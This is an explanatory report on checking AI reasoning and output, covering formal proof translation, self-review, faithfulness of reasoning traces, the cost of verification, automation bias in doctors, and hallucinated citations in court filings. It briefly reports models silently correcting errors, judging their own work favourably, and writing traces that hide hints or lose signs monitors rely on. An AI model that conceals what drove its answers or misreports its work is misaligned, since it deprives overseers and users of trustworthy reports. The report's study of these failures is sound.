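Suppose a translator receives 100 sound steps and 100 altered ones. The prover refutes 4 of the sound steps and proves 30 of the altered ones, and 10 of the 200 inputs produce no usable output. These failures are 2%, 15% and 5% of all inputs, so the minimum error rate is 22%. The true rate could be much higher, because a translator can discard a step's content without raising the minimum. One that turned every sound step into "0 = 0" and every unsound step into "0 = 1" would score 0%.

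All four specialised translators often corrected errors silently. Goedel was the best of them at preserving sound steps, but it made the most silent corrections on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training models to produce statements that a prover can prove. The four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did this less often. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower minimum rate of silent correction than Goedel on every set, although they are much larger.

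Someone who relies on a formal proof should read the formal statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof, and compare its variables, premises and conclusion with the original step. Translating a deliberately false version of the step also helps, because if the prover proves that version too, the translation is faulty.

### Legal, clinical and financial steps

Several of the 2025 systems that Cornish and colleagues cite for checking reasoning step by step are for mathematics. Yu and colleagues also list hybrid systems, in which a model translates a problem for a symbolic solver (a program that derives conclusions from formal statements) or a rule checker tests the model's steps. One of these, from 2026, answers questions about a supplied text. Evidence from mathematics is a weak guide to how faithfully a model would translate a contract or a patient's history, whose wording is more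 open to interpretation.

Within a legal, clinical or financial chain, some steps are much easier to formalise than others:

| Field | A program or proof checker can settle | A source or a person has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Law | When a period ends; whether there is a finding on every element of a rule | Whether a letter counts as notice; whether a delay was reasonable |
| Medicine | A dose based on weight; a unit conversion; whether a result exceeds a cut-off | Whether the cut-off suits this patient; what a group of symptoms suggests |
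| Finance | Interest; whether columns add up; whether a ratio breaches a loan's limit | Whether a forecast is plausible; whether an obligation counts as debt |

In the limitation example, the formal statement could be that if the breach was on 10 March 2019, the period is six years and the buyer sued on 3 June 2024, then the claim is in time. A proof checker can confirm that inference, but not that the statute sets a six-year period or that the dispute is a contract claim. Silent correction is a risk here too. If the chain gives the period as five years, the translating model may replace it with the correct six from its training. The checker will then accept the proof, while the false period stays in the text the lawyer reads.

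Exceptions also make reasoning in law and medicine harder to check. One new fact can reverse a conclusion, whereas adding a premise to a mathematical proof never invalidates it. A dose that is right for a patient's weight may be dangerous if the patient has kidney disease. The formal rule has to include the exceptions as conditions, such as "the patient has normal kidney function", and someone has to check each one. Otherwise, a valid proof can still reach a wrong conclusion.

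### A model reviewing its own work

The cheapest way to check a chain of reasoning is to have the model that wrote it review it. Early results were poor, and GPT-4 invented edges when it checked finished graph colourings. Some Qwen3 models also made new arithmetic errors while rechecking a running total. Several methods from 2023 were designed to improve self-review. In Self-Refine, a model revises its answer using its own comments. In Reflexion, it carries those comments into its next attempt, and in CRITIC it can also consult tools. Yu and colleagues find that such loops can correct errors, but that repeating a loop does not by itself show that an error was fixed. A self-check can also repeat the false premise behind the original error.

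A model can correct the step a user points out without fixing the rest of its answer. In the remainder problem, it might change step 3 to show that 1024 leaves a remainder of 1, but keep the old products and the 27. After any correction, the user should check that the model has redone everything that depended on the mistake.

Thinking and training have both made models better at judging steps. Turning on thinking raised the share of AgentProcessBench steps that Qwen3-8B labelled correctly by 6.1 percentage points, and its accuracy on the first error by 5.3 points. Fan and colleagues also trained a model on 800 of the labelled runs, and the share of steps it labelled correctly in 200 other runs rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. The models were judging recorded runs, mostly produced by other models, so these gains do not show how often a model would find and repair an error in its own reasoning.

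A model may also favour its own work. Pan and colleagues list this self-preference among the known biases of AI judges, along with sensitivity to the order in which answers appear. The same problem affects published test results. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that if a language model supplied the rewards during training, using the same family of models to grade the result makes the test circular, because the trained model may only have learned to produce answers that judge scores highly.

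A model from another company is therefore a better reviewer, though it may make some of the same mistakes. It should receive the original question and the steps, but not the name of the model that wrote them. Leaving out the final answer too makes the reviewer work out where the steps lead, which would expose a contradiction like the one in the second chain. The user can then check disputed calculations with code and disputed facts against a source.

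### What a written trace can leave out

All these checks apply to the text of the reasoning trace, which may not reflect what determined the answer. One way to test this is to add a hint to the prompt, such as "a colleague thinks the claim is out of time", and compare the model's answers with and without it. If the hint changes the answer but the trace never mentions it, the trace has left out something that affected the answer. *A Reference-Free Score* reports that, according to studies of recent reasoning models, traces may fail to disclose such influences.

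Another method is to edit a sound trace, for example by replacing "six years" with "five years", and have the model continue from there. If the answer changes to "out of time", the model was using that step. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the step, but it may also have corrected the error without writing the correction down, or reached the answer from other steps in the trace.

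Shen and colleagues had two experts judge whether reasoning chains from four models were faithful. The questions covered logic, mathematics, biology and general fact. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old.

| | Trace judged faithful | Trace judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The experts judged the trace unfaithful in 23% of the chains with right answers and faithful in nearly half of those with wrong answers. A trace with an arithmetic slip, for example, is faithful if the slip led to the answer.

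The experts could not observe the models' internal reasoning, so they relied on visible signs, most often skipped steps and one-sided explanations. A skipped step may only mean that the model wrote briefly, so the labels identify suspicious traces but do not prove what caused an answer.

Shen and colleagues then tested 11 methods, including two simple baselines, against the experts' labels, using a score from 0 to 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms. A language model that judged the whole trace scored between 42 and 79, depending on the subject and on which model had written the trace. A method that adds mistakes to the trace and checks whether the answer changes scored between 15 and 67, and did best in mathematics, where each step tends to depend on the one before. The judge had an advantage because it looked at the same visible signs as the experts, so its higher score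 does not show that it is better at identifying what determined an answer.

Training can also make traces less informative. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which penalising a model for long traces removed signs that monitors could have used, with little loss of accuracy. A short, tidy trace is therefore not evidence that the answer depended only on the steps shown.

How much this matters depends on what the user needs from the trace. A lawyer who has checked every source and inference in an argument can use it, whatever made the model produce it. But a sound trace is weak evidence of how the model will handle the next case. If the answer came from a hint about what the client wanted rather than from the stated reasoning, the model may give the wrong answer when a client wants something else, and the lawyer could not have foreseen this from the first trace.

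## Deciding when to rely on an answer and who reviews it

After checking, a lawyer may have a confirmed statute, a correct date calculation and one cited case that no database contains. The lawyer still has to decide what to do with the answer. Yu and colleagues treat this decision separately from detecting errors, because a system can recognise that it is uncertain and still release an answer it should have verified or withheld. A policy fixed in advance could look like this for the limitation claim:

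| Result of checking | Action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The sources confirm every fact that matters, and the steps follow | Rely on the answer | The statute gives six years and the dates are right |
| Someone can settle an open point at reasonable cost | Check further | Nobody has opened the statute yet |
| The question leaves out a necessary fact | Ask for it | The file has no delivery date |
| An essential claim is still unknown after a proper search | Withhold the answer | It rests on a case nobody can find |
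| The answer depends on professional judgement | Pass it to an expert | An email may have extended the deadline |

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right, *L* the loss if someone acts on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of a check. Acting without the check loses (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. A perfect check removes that loss and costs *c*. Skipping it is therefore justified only if

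(1 − *p*) × *L* < *c*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *c*/*L*

If a check costs $200 and a wrong answer would cost $50,000, *c*/*L* is 0.004, so skipping the check makes sense only if *p* is above 0.996. An answer that is 99% likely to be right has an expected loss of $500, more than twice the cost of the check. If the loss were $1,000, skipping the check would make sense at any *p* above 0.8.

A reviewer can use the same calculation to decide which step to check first. In the earlier estimate for the limitation claim, the model recalled the statutory period correctly 85% of the time and compared the dates correctly 99% of the time. With $50,000 at stake, looking up the statute reduces the expected loss by up to $7,500, while rechecking the comparison reduces it by at most $500.

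Real checks miss some errors. A check that catches a share *d* of them saves an expected *d* × (1 − *p*) × *L*. With *d* = 0.5, the threshold for skipping the $200 check falls to 0.992 because the check is worth less. But at *p* = 0.9, the check reduces the expected loss only from $5,000 to $2,500, so a more expensive check that catches more errors may be worth the money. False alarms add to the cost because someone has to investigate them.

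The rule also assumes that *p* is known. To show at the 95% confidence level that *p* is above 0.996, an organisation would need about 750 similar past answers without an error. A model's own confidence is a poor substitute for that record. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a study of Indian law, reports a high-confidence error rate that peaked at 31.7% and particular difficulty with recent changes to statutes. At that error rate, the expected loss in the example would be $15,850.

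The loss has to include harm to other people, because a lawyer who counts only their own embarrassment will check too little if the client bears most of the loss. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that court sanctions correct for this by leaving lawyers worse off if they skip a check than if they do one. A loss that would ruin the person who bears it should also count for more than its average value. A professional duty may require a check regardless of the calculation.

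When no check is available, the choice is between using the answer and withholding it. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, a right answer is worth *B*, a wrong one loses *L*, and withholding is worth nothing, then using the answer is better on average than withholding it only when *p* > *L*/(*B* + *L*). With *B* = $2,000 and *L* = $50,000, *p* must be above about 0.96. Model scoring that penalizes wrong answers uses the same arithmetic.

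### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of questions a system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Here are three invented policies for a system that would get 850 of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all. The system passes any question it doesn't answer to an expert, who charges $200 per question and is always right. Each wrong answer costs $2,000.

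| Policy | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Sent to the expert | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 150 | 15% | 0 | $300,000 |
| Answer when fairly confident | 70% | 42 | 6% | 300 | $144,000 |
| Answer only when almost certain | 10% | 1 | 1% | 900 | $182,000 |

The third policy has by far the lowest selective risk, but only because it sends almost every question to the expert, including 751 that the system would have answered correctly. It costs only $18,000 less than sending every question to the expert. A supplier who advertises "99% accurate" without giving the coverage could be describing this policy.

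In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) describe their system CORA, which retrieves passages from dermatology guidelines and textbooks and judges whether they are sufficient to answer a question. With GPT-5 writing the answers, CORA correctly answered 93.0% of the questions for which it had judged the passages sufficient, which were 45.5% of the total. GPT-5 without retrieval scored 92.7% on the same questions. A clinic that used CORA's judgment to decide which questions to answer would have a selective risk of 7% and would need another way to handle more than half its questions.

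### Cheap screens before stronger checks

An organisation can run every answer through a quick screen and reserve slower checks for the answers it flags. The screen might test whether each citation exists, rerun the calculations and compare several of the model's answers to the same question.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A screen that costs $1 per answer flags 70 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. A reviewer who costs $200 per answer examines those 160 and catches 63 of the 70 errors. This costs $33,000 in total and lets 37 errors through. Sending all 1,000 answers to the same reviewer would cost $200,000 and let about 10 through. The full review costs $167,000 more and prevents 27 more errors, so it is worth the money if an average error costs more than about $6,200. An answer with much more at stake should go straight to the reviewer.

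Multiplying the two stages' catch rates, 70% and 90%, gives the correct overall rate only if the reviewer catches flagged errors at the same rate as in earlier tests. The errors that reach the reviewer may be harder to catch than average. Two screens in a row can also miss the same errors. For example, a consistency test and a second model may both accept an outdated rule.

The organisation therefore needs to test the whole sequence, including the people in it. It can take past cases with known answers that it did not use to set the thresholds, add some planted errors, run them through every stage, and count how many wrong answers come out at the end. Once the system is in use, someone should also review a random sample of the answers the screen passed. In the example, 30 of those 840 answers are wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain three or four errors on average that nobody would otherwise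 have looked for.

### How well people catch wrong advice

The final reviewer in such a sequence is usually a person who has already seen the model's answer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes that person less reliable than assumed in the calculations above. The most direct tests of this bias come from medicine.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. The adjusted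 difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

That average includes three cases with sound advice. If the planted errors caused the whole difference, the gap on the three affected cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the gap might have been larger if everyone had read the suggestions. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows the harm from wrong advice but not whether the doctors would have done better alone. It also didn't compare trained doctors with untrained ones, so the training may have reduced the harm, but the effect was still large.

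*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form of the advice matters. The study randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases. Any wrong advice was a mistake GPT-4 had actually made. The last column shows how often a radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's when GPT-4 was wrong. Where there are two figures, the first is for cases with a correct explanation and the second for cases with an incorrect one.

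| Output | GPT-4's first diagnosis correct | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25%, 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% | 63%, 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 points above the group without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The table supports this only in comparison with the list of five, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with a reasoning chain as with almost no explanation. Part of the gain probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned in steps. The reasoning gave no significant benefit on cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, though that analysis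 left out many of the cases where the advice could make a difference. The percentages in the last column are based on only four to seven cases per format.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested diagnostic advice from an image classifier, which a language model explained to some participants. Among 623 members of the public, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.6 percentage points on its own and by 21.1 points with an explanation from the language model. Among 153 primary care doctors, wrong advice had almost no effect on accuracy. But the doctors' first diagnosis had been right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they had few correct diagnoses to abandon.

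Xu and colleagues also randomised whether people saw the AI's suggestion before or after making their own diagnosis. Participants counted as deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. Among doctors given language-model explanations, seeing the AI's suggestion first raised the deferential share by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, although the order made no difference to final accuracy overall. But Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions helped most when doctors received them before forming a hypothesis. Reviewers who decide first are probably better at catching errors but benefit less from good advice.

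Experience helps too, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment, without a language model, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) notes that a more accurate model's remaining errors can be harder to catch, because people come to expect correct answers.

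Citations can have a similar effect. Chanda and colleagues had 46 doctors answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and the passages it cited. This time a weaker model, Llama 4 Scout, wrote CORA's answers. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. When a doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no cited passage supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

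The comparison was not randomised. The doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to change their minds may have read the passages more generously. Even so, the result fits the earlier warning about real sources that do not support a claim.

Reviewers can guard against this by finding the exact words that support a claim before they accept it. They should also be able to answer the question themselves, and should note their own view first when the stakes justify the time. An organisation can measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting a few known errors in test files, then use it as *d* in the cost rule. Across all 48 decisions above, the doctors kept their right answer 65% of the time. If a $200 reviewer caught 65% of errors, the expected loss from an answer with *p* = 0.9 and $50,000 at stake would still be $1,750 after review.

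These studies used written cases or images rather than patients, and all the professionals were clinicians. Lawyers and financial analysts may behave differently. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often, but self-reports are weak evidence of behavior.

### Whether checking cancels the time saved

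People usually use a model to save time, but careful review takes time. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) defines a tool's net value as the efficiency gain minus the cost of verification, and hypothesizes that for lawyers the two will often cancel out. He reasons that lawyers must check everything because they have strict duties of accuracy, while models have no reliable connection to the facts and don't show how they reached an answer. In a shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, he adds that the more people trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients and the more important checking becomes.

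Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* describes a research task that would take a lawyer ten hours. A model does the work and cites 25 cases, but confirming that each case exists and supports the point could take eight hours or more. Eight hours is about 19 minutes per case. The lawyer would save almost six hours if each check took ten minutes, but nothing if it took 24. Whether using the model saves time therefore depends on how long each check takes, which nobody in the dispute has measured.

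Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) replies that lawyers already verify the work of juniors and experts, so AI adds no new duty, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from a blank page. It also criticises Yuvaraj for offering no time-and-motion data, though it supplies no timings of its own. A reader commenting on the article points out that checking AI output involves more work than ordinary checking, because proving that an invented case doesn't exist can take longer than reading a real one, and the lawyer also has to look for what the model left out.

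Many answers are easier to check than to produce. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) adds the examples of code, which a user can run, and web links, which a user can click, though the user still has to read the page.

An answer is easiest to check when it contains everything needed to test it or points to the exact place to look. Recalculating a deadline, running code against good tests and comparing a quoted figure with its page in a supplied contract all take much less time than the original work. A model's draft can also save time when the lawyer already knows the law and can spot a mistake on reading. For low-stakes work such as a first outline, a light check may be enough. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly distinguishes light verification for low-stakes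 tasks from heavy verification for core legal work.

Yuvaraj's argument is strongest when checking an answer means redoing the work. To confirm that no later case contradicts an argument, a lawyer has to run the search that the model was supposed to replace. A doctor who reviews a diagnosis properly has to examine the evidence and consider the alternatives, and an analyst who reviews a valuation has to judge the same assumptions. A model may still improve the result in such tasks by suggesting something the expert had missed, but it may save little time.

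People may keep using a tool even when its output is expensive to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automation keeps getting cheaper while expert checking gets more expensive on long tasks, which encourages people to use unverified output. A firm that times only the drafting will record a saving whether or not anyone checks the output. To find out whether the tool saves time overall, the firm has to add the hours spent checking and correcting errors found later, then compare the total with the time it takes to do similar work to the same standard without the tool.

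## Errors in legal work

Most steps in a legal argument rest on a published source, such as a statute or an earlier judgment. Anyone who can open the source can check the step, and when judges find errors, they often describe them in written decisions. Partly for these reasons, law has become one of the best-documented fields of language-model failure, as *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes. Most recorded errors are the ones that are easiest to see, which are not always the most harmful to clients.

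### From invented cases to harmful concessions

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes four kinds of mistake and a check for each. Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, an American non-profit that publishes court records and builds some of the tools the article recommends. The table illustrates each kind of mistake using the limitation claim, with invented details.

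| Mistake | In the limitation claim | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | The brief cites *Harlow v Dent*, which does not exist | Looking up the citation |
| Real case that does not support the point | The brief cites a genuine case for the rule that time runs from delivery, but that case was about unpaid rent | Reading the case |
| Real case that is no longer good law | The case did state the rule, but a higher court later overturned it | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a decision |
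| Concession or omission that harms the client | The brief concedes a five-year period, or leaves out the email that extended the deadline | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

The first check is free and quick. The Free Law Project's lookup tool finds the judgment behind a citation, and a version for developers compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in the project's database. Commercial citators require a paid subscription, and the Free Law Project is still building a free one. A person without a lawyer can therefore do the first two checks but may have no easy way to do the third.

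No database can settle the fourth, because a brief that wrongly concedes a point may cite only genuine, current cases and draw valid conclusions from them.

Fixing the visible part of an error can leave the rest in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case that led to a sanctions decision in November 2026, a lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations in a brief but kept the false statements of law. The edited brief no longer attributed invented words to a judge, so a search for the quotations would no longer have exposed the problem.

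### Tests of AI-written legal work

Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, tested models on writing briefs from real American cases. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. She doesn't report how often these mistakes occurred.

Harvey has a commercial interest in the result, because a finding that general models write risky briefs helps it sell a specialised product. *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026) quotes a post in which Harvey's co-founder says the company has more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue and over 3,000 customers. The Free Law Project is not neutral either, because Harvey built the test from the project's records.

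An earlier Harvey test is even less suited to estimating error rates. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Toulme, 2026) describes research problems in American case law that Harvey chose because leading models could not solve them, even with web search. The failures are therefore weak evidence of how models perform on ordinary questions.

*Parthenon Law* (2026) examined 1,251 runs in which GPT-5.5, working as an agent in OpenAI's Codex software, produced legal documents that graders marked against lists of criteria. The model met about 80% of the criteria. Among the error classes with clear figures, missing facts were the most common, at 4.7 on the paper's scale, followed by wrong numbers or dates at 3.3 and misused legal rules at 2.0. The frequency of missing facts fits the view that errors that are harder to see are also common.

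The researchers then added a running record of the facts in each matter, a list of what the work had to cover, and a check before release. Missing facts fell to 2.7 and misused rules to 0.8. These results come from the system's own developers. A law office can copy the method without the software by listing the facts and issues in the file before reading the draft, then marking off which ones the draft deals with.

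Scoring each criterion separately can make legal work look safer than it is. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes an outside version of Harvey's general benchmark, with 120 private tasks in 24 practice areas, in which a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion. If failures are independent, a model that meets each criterion 98% of the time passes only about 55% of tasks with 30 criteria. The stricter score is closer to what a client needs, but it counts a missed formatting rule as much as a missed defence.

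### Counting the court cases

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem in court. It held 2,334 cases when Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, described it on 23 November 2026. The quarterly counts for 2026 have fallen:

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases | Cases per day |
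|---|---|---|
| First | 462 | 5.1 |
| Second | 435 | 4.8 |
| Third | 376 | 4.1 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 | 2.2 |

These add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 for all earlier years. The 2026 total is therefore far above any previous year's, even though the count fell from quarter to quarter. This explains why *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) could report in June that filings with invented citations were increasing every year.

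"I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," Charlotin told Robert. The 2,334 counted are few compared with the millions of cases that courts handle. But the count includes only court decisions that discuss the problem, and nobody knows how many filings contain an invented case that no judge mentioned.

Charlotin explains on the database's website that, for a case to be included, the court must have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not normally enough. Hicks reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

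Other trackers use different criteria. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). In one, a police officer used Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement and asked it to make the statement "the most tear-jerking" it could. This is a serious misuse, but it need not involve a hallucination. Another British tracker, kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, has 101 entries, including suspected and disputed errors. Lee warns that many lower-court decisions are never published.

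### Whether the number is really falling

Part of the fall comes from delay. A decision enters the database only after someone finds it, so the latest quarter always looks too low. In October, *Commit or Abstain?* cited a public tracker with 2,203 cases, 1,264 of them from 2026. Charlotin's database now lists 1,273 for the first three quarters of 2026. If the tracker was that database, as seems likely, and the quarters go by date of decision, at least nine decisions from before October were added later. The number is probably higher, since the 1,264 may already have included some October decisions.

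Delay could explain much of the fourth quarter's low rate. It is less likely to explain the whole drop from the first quarter to the third, because 86 more third-quarter decisions would have to be found. Decisions also lag behind filings. A judge who ruled in August may have been dealing with a brief from the previous winter, so the third-quarter figure reflects the tools and habits of several months earlier.

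Changes in detection could raise or lower the count. Opponents and judges will find more invented cases if they check more citations, but fewer will reach the court if lawyers run the same checks before filing. Judges who have grown used to the problem may also ignore a bad citation instead of writing about it. The quarterly counts do not show how much each effect contributes.

It is also uncertain how many of the errors came from AI. A January 2026 version of the database lists 50 decisions dated between 9 and 23 January. Charlotin recorded the AI tool only as "implied" in 44 of them, and only three entries name a product. Judges usually suspect a chatbot when a cited case does not exist, and they are usually right, but people also make citation errors without one. Liu and colleagues' checking software found several in briefs filed before language models came into use.

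Of the same 50 entries, 47 involved something fabricated, usually a case, while 17 involved a misrepresented source and only two relied on overturned case law. Some entries had more than one fault, but none of the listed faults was a harmful concession. This suggests that if models shifted to subtler errors, such as citing real cases for the wrong points, judges would notice fewer errors and the count would fall, even if the arguments were no better.

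Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. The evidence for this is mixed. Liu and colleagues tested eight ChatGPT models released between late 2023 and late 2025 and found no consistent decline in the rate of invented legal citations. Models released in 2026 may invent fewer, and a model that searches a legal database should be less likely to invent a case. A modest fall in invented citations between the first and third quarters is plausible, but the counts are not evidence that legal errors as a whole have become rarer.

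### What happened in particular cases

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed a brief in a New York federal court in 2023 that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Euronews (2025). He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", which appeal courts now quote to other lawyers.

In a more troubling example, a public prosecutor's written record cited a case that did not exist. Police in England arrested a boy in April 2024 over an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) reviewed the boy's case and decided to continue it, and a chief prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The record of the decision cited the non-existent *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529 three times. The boy's lawyers discovered the error after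 the CPS disclosed the record on 7 October, less than two weeks before the hearing.

The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers answered that the legal propositions she had drawn from the case were not in that decision either, and were wrong in law. If they were right, correcting the citation did not repair her argument.

On 29 October, the High Court dismissed the boy's challenge in *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin). The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the outcome. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) points out that the judgment does not mention AI. The *Guardian* reported that it understood the nonexistent case came from an AI summary in an internet search, and the CPS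 confirmed only that the error arose from internet research. The case therefore probably came from AI, but the court did not establish this.

The CPS had already made a similar mistake in an extradition case. Its written grounds cited two cases that did not exist, and a junior barrister copied them into a second document. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that nobody identified them at the permission stage, when the court decides whether a case may proceed. By February 2026 lawyers had found the problem and dropped the two cases from their main written argument, but they did not explain why there. This is a clear example of error reuse between people, because each lawyer who copies a citation from a colleague's document makes it look more authoritative without checking it.

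Opposing lawyers do not always catch these errors. In an Australian murder case, defence lawyers filed submissions containing false quotes and sent them to the prosecutor, who did not check their accuracy, according to Euronews. In a $21 million High Court dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. Bot Mutiny reports that the judge in the case warned of the dangers of relying on AI output "without verification".

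*Commit or Abstain?* notes that such errors have also been documented in judges' own orders. A false authority in an order can do more harm than one in a brief, because the order binds the parties until someone corrects it, and other lawyers may cite it.

### Research tools built for lawyers

Specialised tools search a legal database before answering, which should make invented cases less common. Some suppliers promised citations free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024, published in a journal in 2025) tested that promise on products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The researchers registered their design in advance, so they could not adjust it after seeing the results, and put just over 200 legal questions to each tool. Some questions were about a particular court or date, and others contained a false premise. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was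 wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it.

The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Stanford HAI, an institute at the university where the study was done, contrasts this with an earlier study in which general chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries. The two studies used different questions, so the gap does not measure how much the database helped.

Linking a tool to a legal database does not prevent all such errors. Westlaw's tool gave an answer that cited a nonexistent paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules. The paragraph supposedly made certain deadlines jurisdictional, which would mean that a court could not excuse a missed one. The Supreme Court had held in 2004, in *Kontrick v. Ryan*, that deadlines under a related provision are not jurisdictional. A lawyer who relied on this answer might have told a client to give up a claim that a court could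 still hear.

If errors are independent, a legal memo that relies on five separate answers would have a 39% chance of containing no hallucination when 17% of answers contain one, and a 14% chance when 33% do.

The products have changed since 2024, so the range is not a reliable estimate of their current error rate. *Commit or Abstain?* still cited the range in October 2026, along with a new federal case in which someone admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

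Researchers have more recently tested software that checks citations. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from federal appeal briefs dated 2012 to 2021, before lawyers commonly used AI. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that a database lookup can find two of the five kinds of error, citations to non-existent cases and citations with the wrong case name. Software needs the text of the judgment to find the other three, which are wrong page references, inaccurate quotations, and real cases cited for something they do not hold.

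GPT-5, working as an agent with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about 41% of its flags were right. The best agent handled the two kinds of error that a lookup can find well but struggled with the other three. Limited access to judgments made the results worse, and it also puts people without subscriptions to commercial databases at a disadvantage.

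### What the person who signs must do

Under Rule 11, anyone who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments are based on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. An invented case cannot provide that basis, which was Judge Castel's point. The rule does not mention AI, but it still applies to filings prepared with it. Charlotin records in a January 2026 entry that an Arizona judge found a lawyer in breach of Rule 11 for failing to verify citations.

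Newer rules make the duty to verify AI output explicit. California requires its courts to adopt generative AI policies that address hallucinated output. Its State Bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, according to *Commit or Abstain?*. The Supreme Court of Victoria issued guidelines on AI in 2024. The judge in the Australian murder case said that using AI was unacceptable unless someone "independently and thoroughly" verified the result.

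Lawyers cannot pass the duty to check citations to a client. In one of two English cases that the High Court decided together in June 2025, Dame Victoria Sharp called it "extraordinary" that a lawyer had relied on the client's legal research, Global News reports. People without lawyers must also check the cases they cite. In *D (a child)*, a judge accepted that a mother representing herself had not meant to mislead the court, but said that every party must ensure that their cases are genuine and support the point being made, according to the Law Society of Ireland.

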